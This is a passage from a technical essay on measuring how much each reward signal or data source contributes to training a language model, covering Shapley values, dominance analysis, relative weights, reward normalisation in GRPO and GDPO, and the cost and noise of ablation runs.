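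H's contribution in the running example is either 0.36 or 0.019 with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of 0.171. After 100 random orders, the standard error of H's estimate is 0.017, more than half the gap between H and the safety checker. The gap reaches two standard errors only after about 135 orders. The errors for H and C are exact opposites, because an order that raises one estimate lowers the other by the same amount, so two equally good judges will typically appear to differ by about 0.03 after 100 orders.

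Intervals based on a normal distribution are only approximately right for a finite sample, and the approximation can be poor when a signal adds a lot in a few rare orders and nothing in the rest. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, give guarantees that hold for any number of orders. If a signal's contributions all lie within a range of width r, then

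m ≥ r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

orders are enough to keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For H the range is 0.341. An error below 0.01 with 95% probability takes 2,146 orders by this formula, about twice the 1,117 that the normal approximation suggests. If we know only the variance of the contributions and not their range, Maleki and colleagues' other bound requires 5,816.

Mitchell and colleagues describe drawing orders in pairs, each with its own reverse, which can reduce the error below these figures. If H comes before C in one order, it comes after C in the reverse, so a single pair gives (0.36 + 0.019)/2 = 0.189 for both judges, with no sampling error. With real signals the errors will not cancel exactly, but pairing should help most where two signals are close substitutes, which is where ordinary sampling is noisiest.

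Sampling more orders does not reduce errors in v itself. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to decide which passages to keep in a model's prompt, derives an error bound with two parts. One part shrinks as the number of orders grows. The other stays fixed at twice the largest error in any value of v, because each marginal contribution is the difference between two values of v. If benchmark scores can be wrong by one point, a Shapley value computed from them can be wrong by up to two.

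That is the worst case, in which the errors all push in the same direction. Independent random errors partly cancel, so averaging over sets helps. Suppose every measured value of v has an independent random error with standard deviation s, and we know the value for the empty set exactly. With three signals, the error in a Shapley value has a standard deviation of 0.67s, compared with 1.41s for a leave-one-out value, which is a single difference between two measured values. Computing the Shapley values for all three signals requires measuring seven sets, while leave-one-out requires four.

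## Dominance analysis: comparing signals across all subsets

The helpfulness judge H has a higher Shapley value than the safety checker S, 0.189 to 0.160, even though S adds more than H in half of the orders. Dominance analysis uses the individual comparisons behind this average to check whether one signal adds more than another to every set they could join, or only on average.

Dominance analysis comes from psychology. Budescu (1993) proposed it in *Dominance Analysis* to rank and scale the predictors in a multiple regression by importance, by comparing them in pairs. Azen's doctoral thesis, *Inference for Predictor Comparisons* (2000), separated three levels of dominance, called complete, average and global. Azen and Budescu published a refined version in 2003, and the levels are now usually called complete, conditional and general dominance.

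### The three levels

Take two signals, X and Y, from a total of n.

- X completely dominates Y if v(A ∪ {X}) is greater than v(A ∪ {Y}) for every set A that contains neither of them, including the empty set. There are 2ⁿ⁻² such sets.
- X conditionally dominates Y if X has the higher average marginal contribution at every set size. For each number k from 0 to n − 1, we average X's contributions over all sets of k other signals, do the same for Y, and compare.
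- X generally dominates Y if the average of X's n averages is higher than the average of Y's.

Complete dominance implies conditional dominance, which implies general dominance, but the reverse does not hold. In the running example, H dominates S only at the general level.

| Level | Other signals present | H adds | S adds | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | none | 0.360 | 0.160 | H |
| Complete | C | 0.019 | 0.160 | S |
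| Conditional | none | 0.360 | 0.160 | H |
| Conditional | one (average) | 0.189 | 0.160 | H |
| Conditional | two | 0.019 | 0.160 | S |
| General | average of the three conditional rows | 0.189 | 0.160 | H |

The table gives a developer more to act on than the two Shapley values do, because it shows that H is the better signal when the correctness judge C is absent and S is better when C is present. H and C tie in every comparison, so neither dominates the other at any level.

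Dominance analysis can sometimes rank predictors clearly even when they overlap. In *Conceptual Introduction to Dominance Analysis*, Luchman (2024) predicts the fuel economy of 32 cars from cylinder count, transmission type and number of carburettors. Cylinder count adds 0.726 to R-squared by itself but only 0.108 after the other two, so it overlaps heavily with them. It still completely dominates both, because their contributions shrink too.

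With only three signals, conditional dominance gives the same result as complete dominance. When H and S are each added last, their contributions differ by v({H, C}) − v({C, S}), which is also the difference used to test complete dominance with C present. The two levels can differ when there are four or more signals.

Suppose judges P and P′ each explain 0.36 of the variance alone and correlate at 0.5. Judges Q and Q′ each explain 0.30 alone and correlate at 0.7, and neither correlates with P or P′. P adds more than Q when no other signal is present (0.36 to 0.30), when only Q′ is present (0.36 to 0.053), and when both P′ and Q′ are present (0.12 to 0.053). But Q adds more when only P′ is present (0.30 to 0.12), so P doesn't completely dominate Q. P does conditionally dominate Q, because its average contribution is higher at every subset size. With zero, one, two and three other signals present,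 P adds an average of 0.36, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.12, and Q adds 0.30, 0.218, 0.135 and 0.053. A developer who has P′ but not Q′ should still add Q rather than P.

### Why general dominance equals the Shapley value

A signal is equally likely to land in every position, so averaging over all orders, as the Shapley value does, gives the same result as averaging within each set size and then across sizes. We compute general dominance the second way, so H gets 0.189 again.

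Statisticians have found this measure several times. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (*Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, 2026) trace it to a 1980 textbook by Lindeman, Merenda and Gold, who averaged each predictor's contribution to R-squared over all orders of entering the predictors. It reappeared as "averaging over orderings" in the 1980s, as "hierarchical partitioning" in 1991 and as part of dominance analysis in 1993. Stufken pointed out in 1992 that hierarchical partitioning gives the Shapley value. In 2001, Lipovetsky and Conklin derived it again from game theory.

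The Shapley value, the Lindeman-Merenda-Gold measure and general dominance are the same calculation under three names, so a report that lists 0.189 for H under each contains one result. The three figures would match just as exactly if the outcome were badly chosen. Within dominance analysis, only complete and conditional dominance can give a different result from a Shapley ranking.

### What a clone can change

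Adding an exact copy of C to the running example lowers H's Shapley value to 0.133, which reverses the general dominance ordering of H and S. Neither signal completely dominates the other, before or after the copy is added. Every new set that contains the copy has the same value as a set we had already compared, so H still adds more than S when neither C nor its copy is present, and S still adds more when at least one is. For the same reason, copying any third signal leaves complete dominance between two signals unchanged.

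The argument applies only to the verdict. Luchman's software also reports the proportion of comparisons that each signal wins, which does depend on the count. H beats S in one of two comparisons before we clone C and in one of four afterwards. Cloning can also change conditional dominance. If we clone P′ in the four-judge example, P's average contribution to sets of two falls to 0.160 while Q's is 0.176, so P no longer conditionally dominates Q.

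Adding a copy of the dominant signal can undo even complete dominance. If H and S were the only signals, H would completely dominate S, 0.36 to 0.16. With a copy of H present, H adds nothing and S still adds 0.16, so H no longer completely dominates S. The near-copy C has the same effect in the running example. A copy of the dominant signal can't reverse the dominance, because that signal still adds more than the other to sets without the copy. Copying the weaker signal doesn't help it, since it then adds nothing to any set that contains its copy.

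Complete dominance also avoids the problem of units that Diehl and Wilson described, because it depends only on which of two sets scores higher, and a change of units that preserves order doesn't affect that. Switching from R-squared to AIC can change comparisons that involve averages, because AIC uses the logarithm of the remaining error. Azen, however, reports that comparisons at all three levels are unaffected by switching to other criteria based on squared error, including adjusted R-squared and AIC. If S correlated at 0.42 with the outcome instead of 0.4, for example, H would generally dominate S by R-squared (0.189 to 0.176), but S would generally dominate H by the fall in the logarithm of the unexplained variance (0.284 to 0.263).

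### Credit for a signal with a zero coefficient

General dominance is one of several ways to divide the total R-squared among signals. *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (Grömping, 2007) lists four criteria for a good division. The shares should sum to the total (proper decomposition), and none should be negative (non-negativity). A signal should get no share if its coefficient in the full regression is zero (exclusion), and some share if its coefficient is nonzero (inclusion).

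An older method, proposed by Hoffman in 1960, multiplies each signal's coefficient by its correlation with the outcome. These products sum to R-squared and satisfy exclusion, but Grömping rejects the method because they can be negative. If the verbosity detector V had a correlation of 0.1 with the outcome rather than 0, its share in a model with H would be −0.041.

The Lindeman-Merenda-Gold measure satisfies every criterion except exclusion. Grömping's formula for two signals makes the cause visible. If both signals have variance 1, coefficients β₁ and β₂, and a correlation of r, the first signal's share is

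β₁² + β₁β₂r + ½(β₂² − β₁²)r².

The first term is the variance the signal would explain if the two signals were uncorrelated. The second is half of 2β₁β₂r, the extra variance their correlation adds. The last term moves credit from the signal with the larger squared coefficient to the one with the smaller, and the transfer grows with the correlation.

Suppose the outcome depends only on C, with a coefficient of 0.6, while H still correlates with C at 0.9. C alone then explains 0.36 of the variance, which is all that the two signals explain together. H's coefficient is zero, so its first two terms are zero, but its third is ½ × 0.36 × 0.81 = 0.146. Dominance analysis therefore assigns about 40% of the explained variance to H and the remaining 0.214 to C.

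We can check this by averaging over the two orders. H correlates with the outcome at 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so it explains 0.292 of the variance if it enters first. It adds nothing if it enters second, so its average is 0.146. C completely dominates H here, since C alone explains 0.36 and H alone explains 0.292. The credits of 0.214 and 0.146 do not show this dominance by themselves.

### When a zero share would be wrong

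Whether H's 0.146 is a mistake depends on why H and C are correlated. Grömping draws two causal diagrams with three predictors. In the first, X₁ influences X₂ and X₃, and all three influence the outcome. If we delete the arrow from X₁ to the outcome, the coefficient of X₁ becomes zero, but X₁ still affects the outcome through the other two, so giving it no credit would be wrong. The second diagram swaps the roles of X₁ and X₂, so X₂ influences X₁ and X₃. If we delete the arrow from X₁ to the outcome here, X₁ has no effect on the outcome, and a share of zero is reasonable.

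Both diagrams can produce the same regression with the same correlations, so we can't tell from the scores alone which applies. Grömping treats the transfer of credit between correlated predictors as a precaution against this uncertainty.

Suppose the outcome is whether a program passes all its tests, and the signals are whether it compiles and whether it runs without errors. A program that runs must have compiled, so once we know that it ran, the compilation signal adds nothing and its coefficient is zero. But a program that doesn't compile can't pass any tests, so a developer who wants to know what makes programs succeed has good reason to credit compilation.

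Suppose correct answers tend to be longer because they show more working, but length has no effect on quality. A length score would correlate with correctness but have a coefficient of zero. Giving length credit would be misleading, and a developer who acted on that credit would reward padding.

A judge's score is a measurement and usually doesn't cause the trusted outcome, so the causal question is about the quality it measures. The diagrams don't matter to a developer who only wants to predict the outcome and will keep C. Grömping accepts exclusion as a reasonable requirement in that case, and H's leave-one-out value is already zero.

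### Proportional marginal variance decomposition

Feldman designed proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD) in 2005 to satisfy all four criteria. Like the Lindeman-Merenda-Gold measure, it averages contributions over orders, but it gives the orders unequal weights that depend on the data. To calculate an order's weight, we add its signals one at a time and, after each signal except the last, record how much additional variance the remaining signals explain. We multiply these amounts, take the reciprocal of the product, and divide it by the sum of the reciprocals for all orders. Orders that start with strong signals and leave unnecessary ones until the end therefore get the most weight.

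In the example with a zero coefficient, starting with H leaves 0.36 − 0.292 = 0.068 to explain, while starting with C leaves nothing. As the amount left after C approaches zero, the weight of the order that starts with C approaches 1, so C gets the full 0.36 and H gets nothing.

This makes the shares sensitive to small errors in the coefficients. In the original example, H and C both have coefficients of 0.316, and both methods give each judge a share of 0.189. With about 330 scored responses, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.1. Because the judges are strongly correlated, an overestimate for one usually comes with an underestimate for the other. For example, H's estimate could be one standard error too high, at about 0.416, while C's is one too low, at about 0.216.

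| Method | H, true coefficients | C, true coefficients | H, estimated | C, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindeman-Merenda-Gold | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.178 |
| PMVD | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.081 |

Ordinary sampling error leads PMVD to give H almost four times as much credit as it gives an equally good judge. In Grömping's simulations, with four predictors and 500 repetitions per setting, PMVD estimates also varied distinctly more than Lindeman-Merenda-Gold estimates when predictors were positively correlated, as training signals usually are. They varied less mainly for predictors whose true coefficients were zero. PMVD also takes more computation, because its weights depend on the whole order of the signals and not just on which ones came earlier.

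Grömping recommends PMVD only where exclusion is essential, and suggests computing both measures to compare them. For training signals, PMVD suits only a developer who must divide credit and has decided in advance that a signal with a coefficient of zero should get none.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

Many outcomes for training signals are binary, such as whether code passes its tests or which of two responses people prefer. *Using Dominance Analysis to Determine Predictor Importance in Logistic Regression* (Azen and Traxel, 2009) extends the method to these cases. The three definitions of dominance stay the same, but v must use a different measure of fit in place of R-squared.

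A common measure of fit is McFadden's index, 1 − ℓ(model)/ℓ(no predictors), where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the observed outcomes. Acemoglu and colleagues explain that for a measure's shares to be interpretable, it should never fall when we add a predictor, and it should be 0 with no predictors and 1 for a perfect fit. McFadden's index meets all three conditions for binary outcomes but not for counts. In a model of how often people visit the doctor, it gave a total of 0.156, while a measure that does reach 1 for a perfect fit gave 0.221.

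*Exploring predictors' importance in binomial logistic regressions* (Soares, 2025) applies dominance analysis to records of a bird species on a small island. The regression uses six environmental predictors to model whether an observer recorded the bird at each of 1,678 points.

| Predictor | McFadden's index alone | Added to the other five | General dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remoteness | 0.274 | 0.020 | 0.122 |
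| Rainfall | 0.069 | 0.033 | 0.058 |
| Distance to coast | 0.125 | 0.023 | 0.056 |
| Land use | 0.156 | 0.001 | 0.047 |
| Altitude | 0.074 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| Slope | 0.038 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

Remoteness generally dominates every other predictor by a wide margin, but three of them add more than remoteness does when added last. Its lead comes from what it adds to small sets of predictors, as H's does. Rainfall and distance to coast are nearly tied on average, but distance to coast adds more to small sets and rainfall adds more to large ones.

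The six predictors form 15 pairs. General dominance ranks all 15, conditional dominance ranks five, and complete dominance ranks three. For example, altitude conditionally dominates slope, but when distance to coast is the only other predictor in the model, slope adds 0.018 and altitude adds 0.007. For most pairs, then, which predictor adds more depends on which others are in the model.

### Checking a verdict by resampling

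A finding of complete dominance can depend on one narrow comparison among many, so it may not hold in a new sample. Azen and Budescu (2003) check this with the bootstrap. We repeatedly draw a new sample of the same size from the scored responses, with replacement, and rerun the whole dominance analysis on each one. RDocumentation's *bootDominanceAnalysis* describes the reproducibility of a finding as how often the resamples show the same pattern as the original data. If the data contain several responses to each prompt, we should resample whole prompts, because responses to the same prompt are not independent.

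In Soares's data, remoteness completely dominated land use in 99% of resamples and slope in 98%, so both results look stable. In the original sample, neither remoteness nor distance to coast completely dominated the other. Remoteness completely dominated distance to coast in 46% of resamples, and neither did in the other 54%. The original result for this pair is therefore weak, since a slightly different sample would often have shown remoteness to be completely dominant.

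A high percentage of resamples favouring one signal is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose we compare two equally good signals in a single set. One will lead by chance in our sample, and the resamples will tend to repeat that lead. In large samples, the share of resamples that favour a given signal is spread about evenly between 0 and 1 across studies, so one of the two will win at least 95% of resamples in about a tenth of studies. This may be why Azen, who tested four ways of inferring dominance, found that the one based on the probability of dominance detected it too readily.

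Confidence intervals for how much credit each signal gets have a similar problem. Grömping reports that bootstrap intervals for the Lindeman-Merenda-Gold measure were sometimes too narrow, with error rates up to about twice the stated level, so a nominal 95% interval could miss the true value about 10% of the time.

### Several outcomes at once

A developer may have more than one trusted outcome, such as human ratings of correctness and of helpfulness. Analysing each separately is easy, but *Comparing Predictors in Multivariate Regression Models* (Azen and Budescu, 2006) shows that one signal can dominate another on each outcome without dominating it on the outcomes jointly, and vice versa. Azen and Budescu recommend a joint analysis for researchers who want to account for the correlation between outcomes.

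One signal can have a higher R-squared than another on each outcome separately but a lower one on the outcomes jointly. Suppose two outcomes, correctness and helpfulness, correlate at 0.8. A general judge correlates at 0.5 with both, and a narrow judge correlates at 0.4 with correctness and not at all with helpfulness. The general judge has the higher R-squared on each outcome, 0.25 to 0.16 for correctness and 0.25 to 0 for helpfulness. For a single signal, one joint version of R-squared is the share of the signal's variance that the outcomes together explain. By the formula for two predictors, this share is 0.278 for the general judge and 0.444 for the narrow one.

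The narrow judge ranks higher because it helps predict the difference between the outcomes, and the general judge does not. For a developer who plans to add the two ratings into one score, the general judge is more useful, since it explains 0.278 of the variance in the sum, compared with 0.044 for the narrow judge. The joint measure is the better choice only if the developer needs to tell correct responses from helpful ones.

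### Relative weights as a cheaper approximation

An exact dominance analysis needs a regression for every subset of the signals. In tests reported in *Contribution of Individual Variables to the Regression Sum of Squares* (Shabuz and Garthwaite, 2019), existing software took 0.28 seconds with 12 predictors but could not finish with 20.

Relative weights, which J. W. Johnson proposed in 2000, avoid the need to compare signals across all subsets. We first replace the signals with uncorrelated variables that are as close as possible to the originals. Because these variables are uncorrelated, each has an unambiguous share of R-squared, equal to its squared correlation with the outcome. We then divide each variable's share among the original signals in proportion to their squared correlations with that variable.

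With two signals, relative weights equal general dominance exactly, as Chang and Chen (2025) note in *Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation*. The two measures also match exactly for H, C and S, because S is uncorrelated with the other two. Relative weights therefore share the faults of general dominance. In the example where the outcome depends only on C, they also give H 0.146.

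With three or more correlated signals, the two methods usually give different results. Infinitely many sets of uncorrelated stand-ins are possible, and the choice among them affects the answer. *A hybrid econometric-machine learning approach for relative importance analysis* (2018) notes that Johnson defended one choice by its similarity to dominance analysis, and calls this "not much of a compelling argument". Thomas and colleagues argued in 2014 that the derivation of relative weights is flawed and that researchers should stop using the method. Chang and Chen set the derivation aside and judge relative weights only by how well they approximate general dominance.

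By that standard, the method does well on average but worse when one common factor drives all the signals. It then pulls the credits toward equality, which Chang and Chen call the leveling problem. Their rule of thumb is that leveling becomes serious when the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix exceeds 1.5 times the square root of the number of signals. This eigenvalue measures how much variance the signals share along a single dimension. If all the correlations are equal, five signals reach the threshold at a correlation of 0.59 and ten signals at 0.42. The AI judges of Brazilian essays described earlier gave five sub-scores that correlated at between 0.48 and 0.79, so relative weights may be least accurate for the kind of scores that a single judge produces.

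Chang and Chen (2026), in *Bias Correction for Relative Importance Measures via Doubly Stochastic Reallocation*, prove a version of this for equally correlated signals. With three signals that correlate at 0.9, relative weights keep 39% of the differences between the stand-ins' shares, while the benchmark, which uses general dominance to divide each stand-in's share, keeps 53%.

That benchmark differs from general dominance, and the error from using relative weights in place of general dominance can be smaller or larger than these percentages suggest. If the outcome depends on only one of the three signals, general dominance gives that signal 44.6% of the credit, relative weights give it 43.3% and the benchmark gives it 47.0%, so relative weights are closer to general dominance than the benchmark is. If the outcome is the difference between two of the signals, general dominance gives the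 third signal 7% and relative weights give it 20%.

The 2026 paper also corrects an older alternative to relative weights that uses regression coefficients to divide up the stand-ins' shares. The uncorrected rule gives too much weight to signals that the others predict well, regardless of the outcome being predicted. In one example with ten predictors, it gave one of them 2.58 times its fair share, averaged over all possible outcomes. The corrected version often performs better than relative weights when the signals share a strong common factor.

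Developers with only a handful of signals rarely need either shortcut. For larger numbers of signals, Shabuz and Garthwaite found that 500 random orders approximate general dominance well. Relative weights give one number per signal, so they can't show whether one signal beats another in every subset. They are also computed from a table of correlations, so they don't reduce the number of training runs when v is a benchmark score that takes a training run to obtain.

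## When every comparison needs a training run

Most developers want to know how a policy behaves after training on the signals. In that case, v(S) is the benchmark score of a policy trained on the set S, so measuring it requires a training run, which is expensive. The signals' weights are also fixed before training, results vary between runs, and training changes the responses that the signals score. A signal can therefore be worth more or less in training than it was in a regression.

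### Counting the runs

For n signals, leave-one-out takes n + 1 training runs. Exact Shapley values and dominance analysis take 2ⁿ − 1, one for every subset of the signals except the empty one, which needs no run because it is the model before training.

| Signals | Runs for leave-one-out | Runs for exact Shapley or dominance | Time for the latter at two days per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 14 days |
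| 4 | 5 | 15 | 30 days |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 62 days |
| 10 | 11 | 1,023 | 5.6 years |

The two-day figure comes from *ReFIne* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to set out their reasoning in labelled sections that a person can check. Four equally weighted rewards covered the correct answer, the order of the sections, references back to earlier sections, and a stated confidence that matches whether the answer is right. Because one run took about two days, *ReFIne* limited its reward ablations to the 1.7-billion-parameter model and removed only two of the four rewards. Testing all 15 combinations of rewards one after another would have taken a month, not counting repeats.

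It is sensible to save compute by using the smallest model, but a larger model may already do what a small one learns from a reward, so the ablation provides little evidence about the reward's value at 8 billion parameters. Sampling random orders also saves less here than with regressions. All orders share the empty set and the full set, but each order of ten signals also needs runs for the nine sets in between, so 20 orders could take 181 runs.

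### Removing a signal reweights the rest

Suppose a developer trains on the plain sum of H, C and S, each with a variance of 1. The signals' own variances contribute 3 to the variance of the sum, and the covariance between H and C adds 2 × 0.9, for a total of 4.8. S is uncorrelated with the others, so it supplies 1/4.8, or 20.8%, of the variance. If the developer drops C, the variance falls to 2, and S supplies half of it.

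The experiment was meant to test training without the correctness judge, but it also more than doubled the safety checker's share of the reward. The new policy might refuse more requests for that reason alone, and the developer would mistake the resulting drop in helpfulness for a measure of C's value.

Multiplying H by 1.95, the standard deviation of H + C (the square root of 3.8), brings S back to 20.8%. In the earlier ablation of C, the squared correlation between the total and the outcome fell from 0.533 to 0.500. With H scaled up, it falls only to 0.513. The loss shrinks from 0.033 to 0.020, close to the 0.019 from a refitted regression, so about 40% of the apparent loss came from the change in proportions.

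A developer should test the rescaled version if they would retune the weights after removing C, and the version without rescaling if they would just delete a line from the configuration file.

Removing a reward and retraining can easily change more than the signal being tested, as the confidence reward in *ReFIne* shows. That reward is 1 − (p − c)², where p is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the trained 1.7-billion-parameter model's average stated confidence was 0.97 when it was right and 0.86 when it was wrong. At those values, the confidence reward is about 1.00 for a correct answer and 0.26 for a wrong one. A correct answer therefore earns 0.74 more from the confidence reward, in addition to 1 point from the correctness reward, so removing the confidence reward removes roughly 43%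 of the incentive to answer correctly. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.1% to 82.4% without it. Sun and colleagues attribute such drops to synergy between the rewards, but a weaker incentive for correctness would explain this one just as well.

Clones also behave differently in training. An exact copy of C changes nothing in a regression, but it changes a plain sum to H + 2C + S, which has a variance of 9.6. The safety checker's share falls to 10.4%, and the squared correlation with the outcome falls from 0.533 to 0.504. The clone therefore has a leave-one-out value of −0.029. Han and colleagues' theorem about copied signals doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when a copy adds nothing once the original is present.

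### How normalisation changes the weights

The weights that training applies also differ somewhat from those in the configuration file. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version of the recipe described at the start, takes each answer's total reward, subtracts the average for that prompt's group of answers, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training pushes the policy toward or away from that answer.

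As *CorrGRPO* points out, the variance of the total contains every covariance between rewards. Correlation therefore changes the size of the update but not the relative weights of the rewards. If our example's variances and correlations hold within each group, GRPO divides by the total's standard deviation, which is 2.19 with all three signals and 1.41 without C. Dropping C raises the push from one point of safety score by 55%, although the weight on S is still 1. Some developers skip the division. Dropping C then leaves the push from S unchanged and reduces the push toward whatever H and C share.

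Adding raw rewards before normalising also loses information, according to Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*. Take two answers and two pass-or-fail rewards. In one group, the first answer fails both checks and the second passes both. In another, the first fails both and the second passes only one. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in either case. GDPO normalises each reward within the group first and then adds them, which gives ±1.41 for the first group and ±0.71 for the second. (A final step rescales everything across the batch.)

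Liu and colleagues found that GDPO beat GRPO on tool use, mathematics and coding, with gains of up to 6.3% on AIME, a mathematics competition. The advantage was less consistent when Olaleye and colleagues compared the two methods on tool calls. With two rewards, accuracy on held-out prompts was 0.479 for GRPO and 0.474 for GDPO. With three rewards, it was 0.397 for GRPO and 0.446 for GDPO, and with four it was about 0.52 for both.

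Normalising each reward separately can also magnify trivial differences. In those tool-calling runs, the length reward varied only between 0.61 and about 0.76 among answers that earned any accuracy reward. If every answer in a group earns some accuracy reward, GDPO scales these differences up to the same spread as any other reward. Removing the length reward could then help under GDPO but make no difference under GRPO, so an ablation result depends on the normalisation method as well as the reward.

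Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove the overlap altogether by transforming the rewards into uncorrelated components before adding them. With three or four rewards, this raised the training reward above GDPO's in all ten paired runs. Held-out accuracy did not improve, and with four rewards it was about 0.03 lower. A developer who used training reward as v would have drawn the wrong conclusion. (Training reward is a poor choice of v anyway, because its definition changes with the set of signals.)

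The transformation can even reverse a reward. If two rewards have weights a and b, and a is larger, it pushes the second reward down when their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1.0 and 0.3. In a mathematics run, the accuracy and format rewards had a correlation of about 0.98 early on, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training while accuracy kept rising. Olaleye and colleagues advise developers to merge near-duplicate rewards or leave them untransformed.

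A milder rule appears in *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), which describes training a medical model on several reward models. It divides each reward's weight by 1 plus the sum of the absolute values of its correlations with the others. In our example, H and C would each get a weight of 1/1.9, or 0.53, and S would supply 48.7% of the total's variance. That share would change only to 50% if C were dropped and to 48.9% if C were cloned, so ablations would be much easier to interpret. However, the rule treats all correlation as redundancy. Two accurate judges lose weight for agreeing on good answers, and a signal with a correlation of −0.9 loses as much weight as a near-copy, although it pulls the policy in the opposite direction.

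### Differences smaller than the noise

Two training runs with identical settings give different policies, because the order of the data and the sampling of answers are random. Suppose repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, and we want to detect a true difference of δ between two versions. The usual formula for the number of runs per version is

2 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ².

The 1.96 sets the threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the values of v from our running example and σ = 0.02, detecting H's leave-one-out value of 0.019 takes about 18 runs per version, or 36 in total. At two days each, those runs would take 72 days. The safety checker's value of 0.16 is eight standard deviations, so it would show up in a single pair of runs. A small ablation study can therefore find the signals that matter a lot, but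 it can't show that the others are dispensable.

Testing all three leave-one-out values this way takes 72 runs, 18 for each of four versions. Comparing Shapley values can take fewer. The gap of 0.029 between H and S is the average of two differences, v({H}) − v({S}) and v({H, C}) − v({C, S}), and averaging reduces the noise. Four repeats of all seven sets, or 28 runs, would detect the gap with the same power. With only a few signals, noise can affect the number of runs needed more than the number of sets does.

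Real noise can be larger than 0.02. In Sun and colleagues' ablation of their 1.7-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 84.1% on GSM8K, compared with 81.5% without the reference reward and 82.4% without the confidence reward. When they trained the model with the full method three more times, using the same settings, it scored 74.5%, 79.8% and 83.0%, a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The average of these reruns, 79.1%, is below the scores of both ablated versions. Anyone who had used the first rerun as the baseline would have concluded that both rewards do harm. If the true standard deviation is 4.3 points, detecting the 2.6-point drop from removing the reference reward would take more than 40 runs per version.

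The paper's ablation table gives these GSM8K scores with margins of only 0.6 or 0.7 points. Those margins come from testing the same trained model ten times, so they reflect the randomness in its answers but not in its training, which is the larger source of randomness here.

Starting both versions from the same random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, is easy, but the tool-calling experiments suggest that it may not cancel the noise when we subtract one result from the other. With three rewards, the training rewards of the two main methods had standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.007 across seven shared seeds. If the runs were unrelated, the differences between the two methods would have a standard deviation of about 0.009, which is what the reported effect size implies. Even repeating one run with the same seed changed the result by about 0.006.

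The number of seeds also limits what a test can show. Olaleye and colleagues used a test based on the ranks of the paired differences. If one method does better on all of seven seeds, the test gives a p-value of 0.016. With three seeds, the p-value can't fall below 0.25, however large the differences are.

### Nine datasets, nine training runs

In one case, the mathematics of training makes most of the runs unnecessary. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine and colleagues, first posted in December 2025 and since revised) assigns values to nine sources of preference data. The sources are parts of UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with scored responses, divided by where the prompts originated. Tamine and colleagues used nine training runs, whereas computing exact Shapley values by brute force would take 511.

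The method relies on training algorithms that learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and the related IPO. Their loss depends only on how far training has shifted the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses from its value under a reference model. The best shift for a given dataset is therefore the same whichever reference model we start from.

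Now suppose we train on the datasets in sequence, using the result of each stage as the reference for the next. If every stage reaches its exact optimum, the shifts add up. Writing π₀ for the base model and πᵢ for the model trained on source i alone, the model trained on a set S satisfies

log π_S(y) = log π₀(y) + Σ [log πᵢ(y) − log π₀(y)] + a constant,

where the sum runs over the sources in S and the constant is the same for all responses y to a prompt. If one source alone raises the log-odds of a good answer over a bad one by 0.5 and another raises them by 0.3, training on both raises them by 0.8, in either order. Nine single-source models are therefore enough to score a fixed response under all 511 combinations.

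Real training stops before the exact optimum, so Tamine and colleagues checked the formula on four small models. They trained policies in sequence on sets of three, six and nine sources, in three orders each, and compared the log-probability gaps between preferred and rejected responses on 512 held-out pairs. As a baseline, they repeated the same training with different seeds. The reconstruction error and the effect of changing the order were always at most twice the difference between these repeated runs.

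The check suggests that the error is small, but not whether it is random or systematic. Random variation between runs averages out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias in the reconstruction would not. A Shapley value is an average of differences that may themselves be small, so even a small bias could matter. The check also covered only three of the 511 combinations for each model, and it tested log-probability gaps rather than the Shapley values computed from them.

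To calculate v, they had the base model write 16 short answers to each prompt and used the formula to find the one each combination would favour. Three reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2, GRM and UltraRM, then scored the selected answers. The Shapley values were broadly consistent across the three. With Qwen2.5 as the base model, sources with large positive values under one reward model tended to have positive values under the others, and most sources drawn from FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, had values close to zero. ShareGPT and UltraChat, two collections of conversations, differed clearly from the rest mainly under UltraRM. UltraRM comes from the same project as UltraFeedback, so its scores are not an independent check on that data.

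### Sources that repeat each other

Additivity seems incompatible with redundancy. If two sources contain the same information, the second should add less than it would alone, but the formula assigns the second source the same shift regardless of what came before.

Sequential training counts a repeated source twice. With this study's settings, IPO's target is to raise the log-odds of each consistently preferred response by 5. A second stage on the same dataset starts from the shifted model and targets another 5, for a total of 10. Pooling the dataset with its copy and training once would stop at 5, because doubling every example doesn't change the best solution. Additivity can therefore hold for repeated sources, but only if the training procedure gives repeated data extra weight.

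Tamine and colleagues did not test duplicated sources, but they compared sequential with pooled training on their smallest model. The difference was 1.20 to 1.43 times the variation between repeated runs, and it grew with the number of sources. The two procedures ranked the responses differently in 1.3% to 3.0% of pairs. The nine sources are evidently not near-copies of each other, so these results don't show what would happen with two signals as similar as H and C.

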